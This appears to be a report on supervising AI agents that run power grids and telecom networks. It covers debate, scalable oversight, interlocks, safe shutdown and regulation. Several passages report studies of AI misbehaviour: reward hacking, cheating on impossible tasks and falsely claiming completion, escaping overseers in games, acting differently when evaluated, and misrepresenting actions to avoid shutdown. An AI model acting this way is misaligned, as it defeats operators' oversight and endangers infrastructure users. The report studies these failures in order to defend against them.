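Suppose an agent at a grid operator recommends taking one of the three 400 MW lines that supply the city in the earlier examples out of service for maintenance next Tuesday, from nine to five. The agent forecasts that the city will need 640 MW and generate 260 MW at its own power stations, so the two remaining lines would have to carry 380 MW. If one of them tripped, the other could carry the full load with 20 MW to spare, so the plan satisfies the N-1 rule. An engineer has to approve or reject it.

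In a debate, a second AI system argues against the plan. It might object that the 260 MW includes a 60 MW generator whose owner has booked repairs for the same day. Without that generator, the lines would carry 440 MW, too much for one line alone. If the first system replies that the owner has moved the repairs to Wednesday, the engineer only has to check the repair date in the outage schedule. Developers can also train models through such debates by rewarding whichever side convinces the judge.

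The engineer could instead split the decision into smaller questions, such as how much power the city will need, how much its own stations will produce, what each line can carry in that day's heat, and whether the voltage will stay within limits after a trip. Different people or AI assistants answer these questions, and the engineer combines the answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a version called iterated amplification, in which developers train a model on the combined answers. The trained model can then help people with harder decisions.

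In weak-to-strong training, most of the supervision happens before the model sees a new outage request. A weaker model or a busy engineer labels several thousand old requests as safe or unsafe, getting some wrong, and developers train a stronger model on those labels. According to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), this approach usually assumes that the strong model already knows what matters for the task and the labels only need to bring out that knowledge. If that's true, the trained model could recognize an unsafe outage that its supervisor would have approved. But if the supervisor always checked line loads and ignored voltage, the model might learn either which outages are safe or how to predict the supervisor's answers, and both would give the same result on most requests.

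### What experiments have found

Debate between AI models helps people judge claims, though less than an operator would want. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three turns each of at most 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. They started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, probably because about half of them, by design, held a false belief about the topic. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not improve accuracy. Groups of judges with weighted votes did best, reaching 65.3 per cent.

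Debate had mixed results with AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent. It seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79 per cent, although that drop could be chance. These results matter because an operator with thousands of changes a day would have to leave most of the judging to AI.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its score rose while its accuracy fell. The researchers then introduced debate by adding a critic, which they rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy no longer declined, and its peak rose from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. Training on the correct answers reached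 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap.

To get this result, Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, its objections grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. They acknowledge that the limit also stops the critic from explaining complicated objections. A critic could fit an objection about a repair date into 150 words, but might struggle to explain how voltage behaves after a line trips.

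*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that in weak-to-strong training, models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels can surpass the supervisor but still trail models trained on correct labels. Confidently wrong labels do the most damage when conditions differ from those in training, as they could on a power grid during a heat wave.

### When the overseer is much weaker

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that supervision will get harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system widens, especially at machine scale and speed. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this effect in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tries to stop a typically more capable opponent, the "Houdini".

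They measured the gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. A player rated *d* points below the opponent should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

so with a gap of 400 points the weaker player wins about one game in eleven. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then calculated separate ratings for each model as Guard and as Houdini in each game, and fitted curves showing how these ratings changed with general ability.

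They also calculated whether a chain of overseers would help, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every link has to succeed, so two links that each succeed 80 per cent of the time both succeed only 64 per cent of the time. The table gives the estimates for a total gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of links for each game.

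| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among the players by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

A debate judge who guessed would win half the time, so the figure for debate is not as much better than the others as it looks. More encouragingly, judges improved with general ability, while debaters did not get better at fooling them. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mostly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors weren't any harder to spot.

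These numbers don't measure how likely an operator is to catch a dangerous switching plan. The games consist of words and code, with no meters or physical process. The researchers told the opponents to deceive, whereas a grid agent that overlooks voltage may be making an honest mistake. In Wargames, another language model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. It included the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, in 12 per cent of the transcripts, so the results may partly reflect that model's tendencies. Engels and colleagues also tested only single links and calculated the success of chains from those results. The finding most likely to apply to real systems is that some tasks favour the overseer and others the opponent, which gives engineers a reason to choose carefully what they ask a reviewer to judge.

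### What infrastructure makes difficult

The three methods depend on parts people can judge separately, evidence they can trust, and outcomes that arrive soon enough to learn from, but physical networks often provide none of these.

In a second request for the same Tuesday, the owner of a 100 MW power station in the city asks to shut it down for repairs. With all three lines working, they would carry 480 MW, well below the N-1 limit of 800 MW, so a reviewer approves. Another reviewer has already approved the line outage. Each approval is correct on its own, but together the outages put 480 MW on two lines. If one trips, the other is 20 per cent above its rating.

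Grid operators can catch this with a single simulation that includes all the planned outages. It's harder when several agents act within minutes of one another, because a reviewer has to judge each action without knowing what the other agents are about to do or how they will react to it.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can together cause a harm that neither could cause alone. The proof needs only two abilities and a harm that requires both. For instance, one agent may be allowed to switch off a relay for testing, and another to increase the flow on the line that the relay protects. An inspector who checks each agent separately will miss that together they can burn out the line. Spera acknowledges that the proof's counterexample is deliberately minimal and that security specialists have known about such combinations for decades. Of 900 records of AI systems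 using several tools, 42.6 per cent contained a step that needed more than one prerequisite at once. This suggests that such dependencies are common in ordinary software tasks, though most may be harmless.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the stronger conclusion that, when agents exchange messages, a regulator cannot make a list of approved agents such that any two are safe together exactly when both are on it. It describes numbered pairs of agents, such as A1 and B1, that are all harmless alone and become dangerous only when their numbers match. A1 is safe with B2, so both must be on the list. A2 is safe with B1, so they must be on it too. But then the list includes both A1 and B1, which are dangerous together.

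An operator can still test the particular group of agents it plans to run. *Pandora's Toolbox* shows that for agents with limited memory, such a test can in principle always reach an answer, but the number of steps it may need grows exponentially with the number of agents.

These proofs show that a group of agents can be unsafe even when each agent is safe, but they don't show how often this happens. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) says that the pattern of interaction is the primary determinant of whether such systems are safe, which is more than the proofs justify. More usefully, it observes that an early judgement can spread through a group of models whether or not it is correct. If three AI systems review Tuesday's plan, each should therefore give its verdict before seeing the others'.

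Something similar happened in the break-in at Hugging Face. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) of the Cooperative AI Foundation reports that some of the agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. But Anderson adds that an agent was unlikely to find the shared message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may only have made existing misbehaviour worse.

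Overseers also need evidence they can trust, which can be hard to get. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that in many debate experiments the judge lacks decisive evidence. The debaters can read a text that the judge can't see, and they help by quoting the relevant passages. On a grid, the decisive evidence comes from the sensors and records of the system under review, and it may be wrong. Suppose the equipment database gives a line's rating as 400 MW, but a repaired section can carry only 340. After a trip, Tuesday's 380 MW would put that line 12 per cent over its real limit. Two AI debaters that both rely on the database could miss the error. The automatic check that Xia tested had the same weakness.

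Outcomes often arrive too late to correct such mistakes. Suppose the engineer wrongly approves both outages, and each line trips twice a year on average. The chance that either of the two remaining lines trips during the eight hours is about 1 in 270 (2 × 2 × 8 / 8,760). An engineer who labelled past requests by their results would therefore mark about 270 unsafe plans as safe for every one marked unsafe. A model trained on those labels could easily learn to treat the N-1 rule as too cautious.

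### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

Oversight can also change which errors an agent makes. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at AISI examine a plan to hand a growing share of AI safety research to AI agents, which would help produce the evidence that each new model is safe to deploy. The researchers argue that this evidence could look convincing and be badly wrong even if the agents are not secretly sabotaging the research.

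One argument distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what an experiment implies. Only crisp tasks have a clear test of success, and human judgement is systematically flawed on some fuzzy ones. If developers train agents to win human approval on those tasks, the errors that remain will mostly be ones that people don't notice.

Suppose an agent's plans contain 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones a month. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, and training then reduces each kind by the same percentage, leaving 10 obvious and 90 subtle errors a month. Reviewers now catch 18 errors a month instead of 100, so the agent appears to have improved more than fivefold. But the errors they miss have fallen only from 100 to 82. The training helped, but the operator would be making a mistake if it cut back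 on reviews because of the apparent improvement.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems that share weights and training data to make similar errors. They imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new model is safe. If all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption, together they may provide little more evidence than one would. Similarly, if three AI reviewers each miss one dangerous change in ten, and their errors are independent, all three will miss about one in a thousand. But if 5 per cent of dangerous changes fall into a blind spot that they share, all three will miss about 50 in a thousand. Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agent it watches, ideally from a different family of models.

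Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate, or of splitting a task into parts, can handle such errors. Those methods rely on someone being able to recombine the answers to the parts easily, and they don't yet include a good way to combine many uncertain judgements that may all be wrong for the same reason.

An operator that chooses or trains control-room agents by how rarely engineers reject their plans will favour errors that engineers don't notice. If a dozen studies of an outage take their line ratings from one database, any mistake in it affects them all. Agents also sometimes misreport their work when they are stuck. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples.

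However, operators get feedback that safety researchers don't. Bowkis and colleagues are especially worried about research on future AI because a single overconfident assessment could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. A telecom operator sees the results of thousands of small changes every day and can reverse most of them. Even after a blackout, engineers can restore the grid and study what went wrong. So the argument is weak for small antenna adjustments but much stronger for rare combinations of failures, where years may pass before a bad decision has a visible effect.

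Many control room questions have clear answers, such as whether a line is above its rating or how power will flow after a trip. Others require judgement, such as which storms to prepare for. Agents seem to do better on measurable tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports success on ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. But it warns that the agents' methods may have harmed abilities that nobody measured, and that the results may not extend to open-ended research.

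### Can a simulator settle the question?

The best reply to these worries is that grids and industrial plants obey known physics. An engineer who doubts an agent's plan for a grid can calculate the power flows instead of weighing the agent's arguments, as a judge of an essay or a research plan must. A power-flow simulator gives the same answer however persuasive the agent is, and it can check thousands of plans without the fatigue that affects human reviewers.

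*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, an agent that tries to fix problems on a simulated grid. It proposes a change, such as lowering a generator's setting, and runs a power-flow calculation. It then checks that every voltage is within 5 per cent of normal and that no line is loaded above its rating. If a problem remains, it tries again, for up to 50 rounds.

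*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) compared the simulator described earlier with a check of the commands' format alone. In the main test, the format check let through all 421 unsafe commands, while the simulator stopped every one, usually in less than a millisecond. Rafy points out that this perfect score shows only that the software applied its own rules correctly, because the same grid model determined which actions counted as unsafe. When real demand at each node differed from measured demand by up to 20 per cent, the simulator accepted 5.6 per cent of the unsafe actions.

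Simulation helps with two of the three difficulties. An engineer can run both of Tuesday's requests together and see the overload, and can trip a simulated line today instead of waiting years for a real one to fail. Simulation helps much less with unreliable evidence, because the simulator starts from the same records. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a grid agent that has no information that a line needs maintenance, overloads it and burns it out. If the records don't mention the worn line, the simulation won't show that the load would burn it out.

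A simulator can also leave out the part of the physics that matters. *Grid-Mind* (2026), which describes a different system from Argonne's GridMind, lists four successive studies that engineers carry out before connecting a new installation to a grid:

- A power-flow study calculates the steady flows and voltages.
- A contingency study repeats the calculation with components out of service.
- A transient stability study tests whether generators stay in step during the seconds after a fault.
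- An electromagnetic transient study follows much faster changes, including the behaviour of the electronics that connect solar and wind plants.

A plan can pass the first two studies and fail the third. Rafy's simulator uses a simplified power-flow calculation that leaves out voltage, so it could not have shown the voltage rise that blacked out Spain and Portugal. A fuller simulator could have calculated the voltage, but only if it modelled how the power stations actually behaved, and several did not behave as the rules required.

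Other causes of failure lie outside grid physics. A power-flow model doesn't include FirstEnergy's frozen alarm software or an operator who ignores a phone call. A telecom core is mostly software, and engineers can't use physical laws to predict how a 25-year-old router will respond to a flood of messages. They can test a copy of the software, but Microsoft's tests missed a defect that appeared only under a particular load. Physical models are therefore most useful for overseeing power flows and well-understood plant processes, and least useful for the core networks that telecom agents are beginning to reach. Simulation also can't determine whose power should be cut first in an emergency.

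A simulator is a less reliable safety check when an agent can keep submitting plans until one passes. Suppose the simulator wrongly accepts one unsafe plan in a hundred. If an agent submits 50 unsafe plans, and the simulator's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.99^50). Passing the simulator becomes a proxy objective, and the agent's search tends to find unsafe plans that the simulator wrongly accepts, much as training on approval favours errors that reviewers miss. The real figure could be much lower, because most agents would probably find a safe plan first and revised plans tend to resemble one another. An operator can watch for this problem by recording how many attempts came before each approved plan.

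Someone also has to choose which cases to simulate, and agents have done poorly at finding the worst pairs of failures by themselves. Debate could be more useful for choosing these cases than for persuading a judge. A critic, rewarded for finding failures, would name a specific case, such as losing the second line at five o'clock with the 100 MW station shut down, and the simulator would calculate the result. The critic would gain nothing from writing at length, and the engineer would not have to decide which side argued better. The critic could find the conflict between Tuesday's two requests this way, but it could not find that the repaired section can carry only 340 MW, because the simulator would still use the 400 MW rating.

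## Which safeguards can stop a harmful action, and which does the law require?

Several safeguards for AI agents block an action because of its physical effect, so nobody has to work out first whether the agent was mistaken, misaligned or right. A fuse works the same way, cutting off the current whether the cause is a short circuit or somebody's bad decision. Engineers used most of these safeguards long before AI agents existed, but the law requires few of them. Each one stops only some of the five kinds of failure (a bad proxy objective, false information, agents in conflict, a common cause and knowing rule-breaking).

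### Interlocks and independent safety systems

In the earlier example of a tank with a stuck level sensor, a float switch near the top cuts power to the inlet valve, and a spring closes the valve. The valve then stays shut even if the agent keeps sending the command to open it.

Suppose the agent would otherwise overfill the tank once a year, and the switch fails one time in a hundred. If the two failures are independent, the tank overflows about once a century. But if the switch uses the agent's level sensor, and faults in that sensor cause half of the agent's mistakes, the tank overflows about every two years. So the switch needs its own sensor and wiring, and no settings that the agent can change. Engineers call a separate set of sensors, logic and valves like this a safety instrumented system.

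An interlock is the best protection against an agent that knowingly breaks rules. If a repair crew has physically locked a power line open, an agent that ignores the written rule still can't make the line live. But an interlock only stops harms that somebody foresaw and that a device can detect. It does little when an agent pursuing a proxy objective causes harm through ordinary commands. For example, nobody would fit an interlock to stop a base station from going into sleep mode, because that is part of its normal operation.

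Interlocks are also better at protecting equipment than at maintaining service. In the Iberian blackout, power stations disconnected to prevent damage from high voltage, which raised the voltage further for those still connected.

### Limits on the size and speed of changes

A telecom company with 10,000 cells could allow its agents to switch off at most 50 cells every ten minutes. The agents would then need about 33 hours to switch off the whole network. If engineers noticed the trouble within half an hour, the company would have lost no more than 200 cells.

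The limit has to apply to all the agents together, since five agents with their own limits of 50 could switch off 250. A separate program has to enforce it, for the same reason that the float switch needs its own sensor. The limit is most useful when one fault affects every agent, such as a bad update that reaches them all on the same day. It also slows down agents that keep reversing each other's changes.

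A speed limit doesn't help when one small action is enough to do harm, such as reconnecting a line while a crew is working on it. It also misses slow drift towards a bad target. An agent that tilts an antenna by a tenth of a degree a day gets from 4 to 7 degrees in a month, and no single day's change looks unusual. Operators can catch this by also limiting how far a setting may move from the last value an engineer approved.

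These limits can slow the response to an emergency. T-Mobile's network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during the winter storm of January 2026. At a limit of 50 every ten minutes, they would have taken 100 hours. An operator would probably want a higher limit for storms, in which case somebody other than the agent should decide what counts as a storm.

### A simple controller that takes over

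Engineers can also pair an agent with a much simpler, thoroughly tested controller, an arrangement called a simplex architecture. The agent runs the plant as long as conditions stay within a boundary. If conditions reach the boundary, the simple controller takes over, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

The boundary has to lie well inside the danger limit. Suppose the tank must never be more than 95 per cent full. With the inlet wide open, the level rises by 2 percentage points a minute, and the valve takes 5 minutes to close. If the flow falls evenly as the valve closes, the level rises by 5 points in that time (half of 2 × 5), so the simple controller has to start closing the valve at 90 per cent. If it checks the level only once a minute, the level could rise by 2 points between checks, so the boundary has to be 88 per cent.

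This arrangement protects against a bad proxy objective and against rule-breaking, because the boundary is the same whatever the agent's objective, but it does not protect against false information that reaches both controllers. Xia points out that simplex architectures, and similar "safety shields" for learning agents, assume that the monitor observes the true state of the system. With a stuck sensor, the reading would never reach 88 per cent, so the simple controller would not take over.

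Drawing the boundary is also much harder for a grid than for a tank. The last safe moment to take over depends on how thousands of devices will respond, and in Spain the grid's final collapse took 27 seconds. An operator who isn't sure can choose a wide margin, but then the simple controller will often interrupt the agent unnecessarily, and the company will lose much of the agent's benefit.

### Simulation and staged rollout

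A simulator that tests each command before it reaches the equipment would have stopped the scheduling agent from bringing 900 MW into a city over lines with an N-1 limit of 800 MW. It can also stop two agents from taking actions that are safe separately but dangerous together, if it receives both plans. It is least effective when the records it uses are wrong. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* found that a check that relies on the agent's own evidence can share the agent's error.

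In a staged rollout, an operator tests the agent on a small part of the real network first. CISA recommends quick, rough tests on equipment built for testing, then tests on realistic systems with real hardware attached, and only then live production.

Suppose a telecom company tests an agent on 100 cells for 30 nights, and the agent has a fault that appears on average once in 1,000 cell-nights. The trial covers 3,000 cell-nights, so it has a 95 per cent chance of revealing the fault (1 − 0.999^3000) before the agent reaches the other 9,900 cells. Staged rollout is therefore a good defence against common-cause failures that appear quickly.

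A short trial will probably miss a fault that appears only in a rare kind of storm. Adding more cells in the same region would barely help, because they all have the same weather. Microsoft's gateway defect went undetected in a gradual rollout for a similar reason.

A staged rollout could also miss a misaligned agent that behaves better while engineers are watching it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents built on language models may change their behaviour during evaluations. An operator can make the trial harder for the agent to recognize by keeping the same monitoring after the trial ends.

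### Different models at different operators

In the earlier example, 20 utilities share a language model with a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a fault that disables all of them. Suppose they instead use four models, each with the same risk and each used by five utilities. If the models' faults are independent, the chance that shared faults disable all 20 utilities in one year falls from one in a thousand to one in a trillion.

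But the chance that a shared fault disables at least five utilities rises from one in a thousand to about four in a thousand, because any of the four models can fail. The average number of utilities disabled stays the same. Smaller, more frequent failures are usually better than a rare disaster, since 15 working utilities can send power and repair crews to the other five.

Using different models does not protect against errors in shared data, or against a badly chosen target that every utility copied from the same handbook. A utility that picks a less popular model also gets no direct benefit, because its own risk of failure stays the same and its agent may be worse. Utilities are therefore unlikely to arrange this by themselves, and a regulator or industry body would probably have to coordinate it.

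### Why switching an agent off can be dangerous

People who know how to run the system by hand can respond to any of the five kinds of failure if they notice it in time. But they first have to take control from the agent, which can cause another failure.

Suppose an agent helps to balance an island grid when demand is 900 MW. It has set batteries to supply 60 MW and is keeping 20,000 electric water heaters switched off, which would otherwise draw 2 kW each, or 40 MW in total. An engineer sees the agent issue an alarming command and disconnects the agent. The effect on the grid depends on what the batteries and heaters do when their instructions stop.

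If the batteries stop and the heaters start, the grid is suddenly short of 100 MW, or 11 per cent of demand. The engineer has then caused the emergency they were trying to prevent, because the frequency falls and automatic systems may have to cut off customers.

If every device keeps its last instruction, nothing happens at first. But if demand keeps rising by 2 MW a minute and nobody raises the batteries' output to match, the grid will be 60 MW short after half an hour unless other power stations make up the difference. The batteries will also eventually run empty.

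A better design has a simple controller already working and ready to take over. It keeps the batteries running and adjusts them in response to the grid's frequency. It also lets the heaters back on in groups of 1,000, one group every three minutes, so returning all 20 groups takes about an hour. A shutdown plan has to separate removing the agent's authority, which happens immediately, from changing what the equipment does, which happens slowly.

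Grid engineers have already dealt with equipment that disconnects too suddenly. After a loss of data-centre demand in July 2024, NERC formed a task force that October, released a review of the incident the following July and issued an alert in September 2025 (Lauby, 2026, *NERC Large Load Actions*). Like a sudden loss of generation, a sudden loss of demand upsets the balance between supply and demand, though it raises the grid's frequency instead of lowering it.

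Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also do harm. If it has opened one switch to reroute power but has not yet closed another, the customers between them stay without power. Each sequence of commands therefore needs defined points where it is safe to stop.

Many telecom agents are easier to switch off because antennas stay at their current angle and service gets worse only gradually as traffic changes. Cells that an agent has put to sleep are the exception, and they should wake automatically when they lose contact with it.

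Operators may also leave a bad agent running because a shutdown is dangerous. If they have never worked without the agent, they can't be sure that stopping it is safer, and may wait for better evidence while the damage grows. Staff at the Texaco refinery kept their unit going for about five hours when they should have shut it down. Switching the agent off for an hour on a quiet day would give operators practice and show what else depends on it, which might include the program that sorts their alarms if it relies on the same language model. The off switch should not depend on the agent's cooperation, since the Australian Signals Directorate notes that a deceptive system may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down.

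### Advice from the security agencies

The guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 is the most relevant official advice, because they wrote it for operational technology. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks to physical equipment and the way staff can lose their manual skills.
2. Consider whether AI suits the job at all, and whether an established technology would do it as well.
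3. Set up governance and testing, with clear responsibilities for everyone involved.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes.

CISA tells operators to set thresholds at which a system returns to non-AI control, and to make sure that any process using AI can fall back on traditional automation or manual operation. Their incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system. They should also ask suppliers to let them disable AI features themselves.

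The guidance partly addresses the problem of shared evidence. It suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors, including vibration and temperature sensors, and against their own senses. Looking at a tank in person, for example, gives them evidence that the agent doesn't have.

CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. It still relies heavily on keeping a person in the loop, the safeguard that works worst when an agent acts quickly.

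In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published guidance on agentic AI with agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It recommends giving agents access and independence in stages, and reducing them after failures. Under the guidance, agents should not be able to change their own permissions, and people should approve high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions are high-impact, because an agent could otherwise classify its own plan as minor.

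The agencies want organizations to be able to restore an earlier version of an agent known to behave well, and to isolate agents to limit the effects of a failure. Their overall advice, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, is to plan deployments by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

This guidance covers office IT, and some of it doesn't transfer easily to a power grid. For example, it recommends that agents stop and hand over to a person by default when they are uncertain. This is nearly always safe in an office, where an invoice can wait, but on the island grid it could cause the shortage described above. The guidance also recommends "graceful degradation", in which an agent keeps part of its function when something fails. An operator can follow both recommendations by having a simple controller do the essential work while the agent waits, but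 the guidance doesn't explain this.

Its rate limits also need adapting. They limit an agent's computing use and interrupt long-running tasks, but they would not prevent an agent from quickly switching off a thousand cells.

Both documents are only advice. CISA describes its own as voluntary and says it imposes no requirements. Neither document prohibits a telecom company from letting an agent control its core network, although the company would struggle to argue that this is the kind of low-risk task for which the Five Eyes agencies recommend agents.

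### The EU's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act creates legal duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Suppliers must manage these systems' risks, test them, and make it possible for a person to halt them in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. This implicitly requires somebody to have worked out what the equipment under the system's control, such as batteries and heaters, will do when it stops. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust but doesn't require them. Its non-binding preamble says that a high-risk system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it can't override.

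These duties do not yet apply to infrastructure. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original start date, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Many agents may remain outside the high-risk category even after that date. It covers systems whose job is to keep people or equipment safe, not every system that could endanger them. The European Commission presented draft guidelines with examples in May 2026, and its help pages for the Act apply this distinction to infrastructure. A system that controls fire alarms in a data centre is high-risk, but one that optimizes a digital network or predicts its load is not, because it has no "direct safety function".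 RAN Guardian, which reallocates radio capacity for crowds, looks much more like the second kind. So does an agent that puts cells to sleep, although it could prevent someone from making an emergency call.

It is less clear which power grid systems are high-risk. The Commission's draft excludes forecasts of electricity demand and of grid imbalances, though it accepts that a bad imbalance forecast could mislead its users and affect the grid's stability. It also excludes a system that warns of a coming outage, partly because the system doesn't act by itself and an operator decides what to do. By that reasoning, an agent that did act by itself could well be high-risk, as is a system that adjusts traffic lights. But none of the draft's electricity examples is a system that switches equipment.

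Some high-risk systems differ only slightly from systems that are not high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions such as grid stability. In the Commission's examples, a system that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check is not high-risk. A supplier could presumably influence how its product is classified by how it describes the product.

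The examples may also change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission has no formal timetable for adopting the guidelines.

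### Reliability standards for power grids

NERC has no reliability standard for AI that operates the grid. Its current project on "computational loads" concerns data centres and cryptocurrency miners as very large electricity customers, not AI as a grid operator, according to Mali's *Reliability Compliance Update* (2026) for the grid operator PJM. Schlottmann's *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs* reports that NERC has told the US Department of Energy it will identify and monitor the risks of using AI.

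Some existing rules still apply to agents on the grid. Schlottmann, who works for a power-services company, notes that AI does not change a utility's basic obligations. NERC's existing standards are mandatory in the United States, and their requirements include protective relays and the ability to survive the loss of a component. If an agent pushed the city's lines past their N-1 limit, the utility would be just as responsible as if an engineer had done it.

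This is an advantage over telecom networks and many industrial plants. Standards like these regulate the result, so they remain useful whatever software a utility buys. But they don't require a utility to test an agent in stages or keep a way to operate without it, so a regulator might learn of a dangerous agent only after it had broken a limit.

### Montana and the off switch

Montana came close to requiring an off switch. As its sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, introduced it, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mostly protected people's right to own and use computers. One section dealt with critical infrastructure that an AI system controls "in whole or in part", and it gave the organization using the system three duties:

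- It had to be able to disable the AI system's control and return to human control within a reasonable time.
- During a full shutdown, it had to consider the disruption that the shutdown might cause.
- It had to have a plan for running the facility without the AI system, review the plan every year and test it.

The legislature then removed all three. The version that the governor signed in April 2025 requires only that the operator write a "reasonable" risk management policy after deploying the system. The policy must consider a recognized framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Montana Legislature's final text doesn't require anyone to test the policy and names no penalty for failing to write one. It also cites "ISO/IEC 4200", probably meaning ISO/IEC 42001. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial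 intelligence system* (2025), a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

The final law also covers fewer systems. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), it applies to 22 kinds of facility, including power plants, water systems, telecom networks and large factories. But it covers an AI system only if the system makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, and it doesn't define "consequential decision". It exempts "networking" technologies, and a telecom company might claim that its agents qualify. It also exempts many systems that give recommendations in ordinary language, as the advisory agents in control rooms do.

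There is a reasonable case for the change, because returning to human control can be the wrong response. Nobody can balance a grid by hand every few seconds, and a company that took the original wording literally might replace an agent with something worse. The introduced bill also covered any system based on machine learning, including simple ones that cause little trouble. "A reasonable amount of time" differs greatly between a grid and a water tank, so companies would have had to guess what the law required. Zolnikov made a broader argument, telling Pluribus News that most states were "going in the wrong direction because of fear-mongering" and that this was unfair to business.

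The case against the change is stronger. The introduced bill already dealt with the danger of a shutdown by requiring companies to consider the disruption and test a fallback. It required companies to be able to switch an AI system off, but let them decide whether to do so. Anyone could have checked for that ability by watching a test, whereas a company can satisfy the final law with a policy even if nobody at the plant has ever tried to work without the agent. Because the policy is written after deployment, a company can also go without one during the most dangerous period, when its staff know the agent least. The legislature could have fixed the bill's real flaw with a few words allowing a return to "human control or simpler automation".

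The amendment may also have made later shutdown rules harder to justify. The Act allows the government to restrict lawful computing only for a compelling interest. The bill as introduced named the ability to shut down AI in critical infrastructure as such an interest, but the final law names only the risk management policy. A future legislature could still pass a shutdown rule, but a state agency or town would have to defend one under a very strict test.

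The table compares the safeguards with the rules, and its "binding" entries include older rules that apply whatever software the operator uses. The binding rules do the least for telecom networks, where agents have the most freedom to act. NERC's standards don't cover these networks, the draft EU examples leave out network optimization, and Montana's exemption for networking could excuse operators even from writing a policy.

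| Safeguard | CISA guidance (2025) | Five Eyes guidance (2026) | EU AI Act (high-risk systems, from December 2027) | NERC standards | Montana law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlocks or hard limits that the agent can't override | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory | Binding for protective relays | Absent |
| Limits on the size and speed of physical changes | Advisory for safe operating bounds | Absent (limits computing only) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
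| Simpler automation that takes over | Advisory | Advisory | Advisory | Absent | Absent |
| Simulation of an action's physical effect | Absent | Absent | Absent | Binding for the loss of a component | Absent |
| Testing and staged rollout | Advisory | Advisory | Binding for testing, absent for rollout | Absent | Absent |
| Different models at different operators | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
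| A way to switch the agent off | Advisory | Advisory | Binding | Absent | Absent (in the introduced bill) |
| Tested fallback without the agent | Advisory | Advisory | Absent | Absent | Absent (in the introduced bill) |
| Written plan for managing risks | Advisory | Advisory | Binding | Absent | Binding |

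## Could these failures add up to a catastrophe?

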